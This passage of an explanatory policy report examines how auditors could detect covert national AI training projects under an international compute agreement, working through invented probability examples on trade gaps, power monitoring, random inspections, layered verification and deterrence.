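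Joint tests have worked before, but slowly. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI verification would be needed sooner, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests that begin unofficially or within each country.

No test can create a shared interest in monitoring. Daley notes that a country in the lead has little reason to give its rivals early warning if it expects its lead to last. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that remains the American view, stronger encryption or better-behaved inspectors will not change it. The US might reconsider if it came to doubt its lead, or to worry more about secret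 Chinese projects than about admitting Chinese inspectors.

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they might leave out whatever was hardest to inspect. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which would have needed inspectors to verify. An AI agreement could similarly cover only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which would exempt most companies and military sites from inspection but leave a cluster of a thousand chips legal.

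## How sure could an auditor be after combining all the sources?

No single kind of record would prove that a covert project exists. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods would each catch projects that the others miss. How well that works depends largely on whether the methods miss the same projects.

### Adding up weak evidence

An auditor starts with a prior probability, which is how likely a covert project seems before anyone looks at the evidence. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if there is a project divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't (the false-alarm rate). Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally likely in both cases.

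In this invented example, an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain company is hiding a covert project.

| Sign | Chance if the company is hiding a project | Chance if it is honest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade gap: it imported more servers than it has declared | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| It has a large power connection that nobody has explained | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| It has hired several engineers who have run large clusters | 60% | 15% | 4 |

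The auditor finds all three signs. If they are independent, the auditor can multiply their ratios, which gives 120. A starting probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the new odds are 120 to 99, or a probability of about 55%.

But an honest company building an ordinary data centre would need both the power connection and the engineers. Suppose half of the honest companies with an unexplained connection have also hired such engineers. Once the auditor knows about the connection, the hires are only slightly more likely at a guilty company (60%) than at an honest one (50%), so their ratio falls from 4 to 1.2 and the probability of a covert project falls to 27%.

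The new data centre could also explain the trade gap, if its servers have arrived but the company hasn't declared them yet. If 30% of honest companies with the other two signs also have a trade gap, the ratio for the gap falls from 6 to 2. The probability is then 11%, a fifth of the original answer, although the evidence is the same.

To avoid this mistake, the auditor would have to study many honest companies to learn how often the signs appear together. The prior is harder to get right, because nobody has data on how often states cheat on AI agreements. If the auditor had started from one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the final probability would have been about 1%, not 11%.

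Finding none of the three signs would reduce the probability from 1% to about 0.1%. That is reassuring only if a covert project would be as visible as assumed in the table. If a careful government could make each sign no more common at its own project than at an honest company, every ratio would be 1, and finding none of the signs would leave the probability at 1%.

### Five hundred false alarms

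Testing data centres, like monitoring chip buyers, would produce mostly false alarms if violators were rare. Suppose that ten of 10,000 data centres hide clusters, and that a test correctly classifies 95% of guilty sites and 95% of honest ones. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the ten violators and about 500 honest sites, so fewer than one in fifty flagged sites would be guilty. Visiting them all would take about 509 inspections, a sixth of the number of field verifications that the IAEA carries out in a year.

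The number of false alarms depends on how small a cluster the agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts (MW), roughly enough for 100 H100s. If there are 30,000, the same test would flag about 1,500 honest sites. If the auditor tested only the 500 or so data centres above 10 MW, the test would flag about 25 honest sites.

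A second test can remove most of the false alarms, as long as it makes different mistakes. The table shows averages for the 10,000 sites when the auditor inspects only those that fail every test.

| | Violators flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| Two tests with unrelated errors | 9.0 | 25 | 27% |
| Two tests, with half of the first test's false alarms repeated | 9.0 | 250 | 3% |

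The last row might describe an auditor who checks power use and then looks for cooling equipment. An honest site that uses a lot of power also needs a lot of cooling, so the second test adds little. Requiring a site to fail more tests before anyone visits it also lets more violators escape. If the auditor required five such failures, and the tests' errors were unrelated, the auditor would miss more than a fifth of the violators.

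An auditor does not have to treat every alarm as an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings:

1. Ask for an explanation.
2. Investigate the particular company or site more closely.
3. Use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows.
4. Ask for the clusters to be switched off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty.

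An 11% probability would easily justify a letter and perhaps a visit, but hardly a shutdown.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which should eventually be able to verify an agreement by itself:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do.
2. Devices that tap the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, combined with trusted computers that rerun samples of the declared work.
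4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering by states.

They want the layers to be largely independent, so that a trick that defeats one does not defeat the rest. Six independent layers that each had only a 32% chance of catching a violation would have a 90% chance together. For comparison, the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But if there is a 30% chance that a government has hidden its project in a way none of the six layers could detect, the overall chance of catching it falls to 63%, and more layers of the same kind could never raise it above 70%.

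The layers can also protect one another. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips' security features would need engineers to do it, and any of them might talk to an inspector.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A violator will exploit whichever task the auditor does worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection in that task. Excellent meters in declared data centres therefore cannot make up for a poor search for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as an agreement's limits get lower, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part to fail.

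In the first layer, chips could refuse to do unapproved work anywhere, including in undeclared clusters. Taps and sensors can't find a cluster they aren't attached to, so Baker and colleagues pair those two layers with two other methods. One is to lock whole servers in the same way as the chips. The other is a chain-of-custody check, in which inspectors track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could reveal a hidden cluster directly.

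Trade and shipping records belong mainly with the chain-of-custody checks, since inspectors need to know where each sampled chip is supposed to be. Intelligence agencies could use them too. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, financial audits, suppliers' information and visits to suspicious sites as supplements, because each is too limited or too easy to evade to complete any of the four tasks alone. Trade records that nobody checks against the actual chips seem to belong in that group.

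These records cannot replace the chip features, taps or sensors, or people who know that the paperwork is false. But checking them can increase the number of people who could report a hidden project, because a government that has to forge invoices and set up front companies needs more accomplices.

The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could probably evade them until research progressed substantially. In June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* was still proposing a system that could be fitted quickly to existing data centres. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre. An audit authority starting now would have to rely mostly on people, site visits and records.

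Even when complete, the six layers are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. An agreement that required states to register 17 chips would need a more sensitive method.

### One project at three levels of access

Suppose a covert project needs 10,000 H100s in one building, which would draw about 12 MW. If it spread the work over 64 sites and lost efficiency at the rate Epoch AI calculates, it would need 22,500 chips. Each site would have about 350 of them and draw 0.42 MW. In both cases, the government imports the chips through front companies and tries to hide them.

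| What the auditor can use | Would it learn that chips are missing? | Would it find one large site? | Would it find 64 small sites? | Would it learn what the chips are doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Probably not (evidence) | Perhaps, if poorly disguised (evidence) | Almost certainly not (evidence) | No (evidence) |
| Confidential records as well | Perhaps, and more likely with 64 sites (modelling) | Perhaps (modelling) | A few at most (modelling) | Probably not (evidence) |
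| Site inspections as well | Probably (evidence and modelling) | Probably, given enough visits (modelling) | Some, but probably not all (modelling) | Perhaps, at the sites it finds (modelling) |

"Evidence" here means experience with smuggling, satellite searches or existing records. None of it comes from a case where a government hid AI chips from an international auditor.

Even 22,500 missing chips would be hard to notice in public records, because Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million of the world's leading AI chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search for their owners. A satellite search might find the 12 MW building if the government disguised it poorly, but Joshua Clymer's program missed two 0.5 MW sites, each using slightly more power than any of the 64 sites would. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden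 Datacenters* that even when analysts find a site, they may not learn who is using it.

Confidential records would show who bought the chips. But if the national ledger had an error of 31,000 chips, as in the earlier example, the auditor could not use it to detect a shortfall of 10,000 or 22,500. Checking one buyer at a time would work better, and the project with 64 sites would give the auditor more purchases to check. But the government could still declare the chips at a lawful data centre and keep them somewhere else.

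Random tests would probably expose that lie quickly. If 1,250 of the data centre's 5,000 declared servers were dummies standing in for the 10,000 missing chips, inspectors who switched on ten servers at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one dummy. If inspectors find no dummies but count too few chips, the shortfall is harder to interpret, as in the Megaspeed case that Epoch AI describes.

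Inspectors who knew that chips were missing would still have to find them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) models how many random inspections in the United States would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a covert network within two years. This simpler calculation uses the same idea, but the numbers of places to search are invented.

| | One large site | 64 small sites |
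|---|---|---|
| Buildings that could hide a site | 540 | 10,000 |
| Random visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | 513 | About 460 |
| Share of the project's chips found at one site | 100% | 1.6% |

Inspectors would need slightly fewer visits to find one of the small sites, because there are many of them. But they would find only 350 chips there, and would then need delivery records or a cooperative employee to find the rest. If the small sites could be in any of 30,000 buildings instead of 10,000, inspectors would need about 1,370 visits.

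The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to register clusters far smaller than 350 chips, so an inspector who found an undeclared cluster of that size could report a violation without knowing what it was doing. Finding out whether the chips had been used to train a forbidden model would take longer, and might be impossible if the operator had erased the files.

None of these results would let an auditor certify that a country has no hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could account for 98.5% of the world's chips, but even then the remaining 1.5% would be more than enough for either version of the hidden project.

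### Does time help the auditor?

An auditor who already monitors a site can accumulate evidence over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter can reveal that an operator is training models at a data centre declared only for running them. The test is applied to five-minute periods and gives a false alarm in about 1% of them. Even the training runs that are hardest to detect trigger it several times as often.

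Suppose such a run triggers the alarm in 3% of periods. With 288 periods in a day, an honest site would produce about three alarms a day and the training site about nine. If the alarms are independent, about three in a thousand honest sites would reach nine on any given day by chance. After ten days, the totals would be about 29 and 86, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the higher total, but a meter could not provide this evidence about a hidden site.

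An auditor may have the best chance of discovering a hidden site before it starts work. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that satellites and ship tracking would work best on undersea sites during construction and maintenance. The heat from a running site would usually be invisible from above. They consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a disguised or underground site on land, but a project on land would also have to take deliveries and install equipment before it could begin.

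In an invented example, a project spends a year buying and installing its chips, with a 5% chance of exposure each month, then trains a model for three months, with a 1% chance each month. The chance of exposure is 46% before training starts and rises only to 48% by the time it ends. If every record reached the auditor five months late, as the IAEA's export reports can, only evidence from the first seven months would arrive before training began, and the chance of stopping the project in time would be 30%.

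A long training run would still need spare parts, which would give the auditor some chances to detect it. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, though not all interruptions required a new part.

But even a large run could finish within months. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could match the estimated computation behind GPT-5 in about eleven weeks. An auditor could spend most of that time waiting for a government to answer its letters. Baker and colleagues note that checking declarations more often usually speeds up detection, but the cost rises roughly in proportion. Saving a few hours would achieve little if governments then took days to decide what to do.

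Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to arrive before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. A warning that comes after training may be too late, because the trained model is a file that someone can copy. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could seize every chip and still not know how many copies existed.

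Late discovery can still stop the next training run, and the completed run loses value over time. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* applies an annual loss of about 39% to the value of finished covert computation. The target in its model is to find a site within about two years, by which time a little over a third of the value would remain.

The prospect of getting caught may also deter a government from starting. In the same paper's simple model, a rational government cheats only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is smaller than the chance of escaping times the gain. If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance must be about 91%. A government that expected a secret AI project to give it a lasting military advantage might see the gain as larger still,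 and an auditor who relied mainly on records could not credibly promise to catch such a government.
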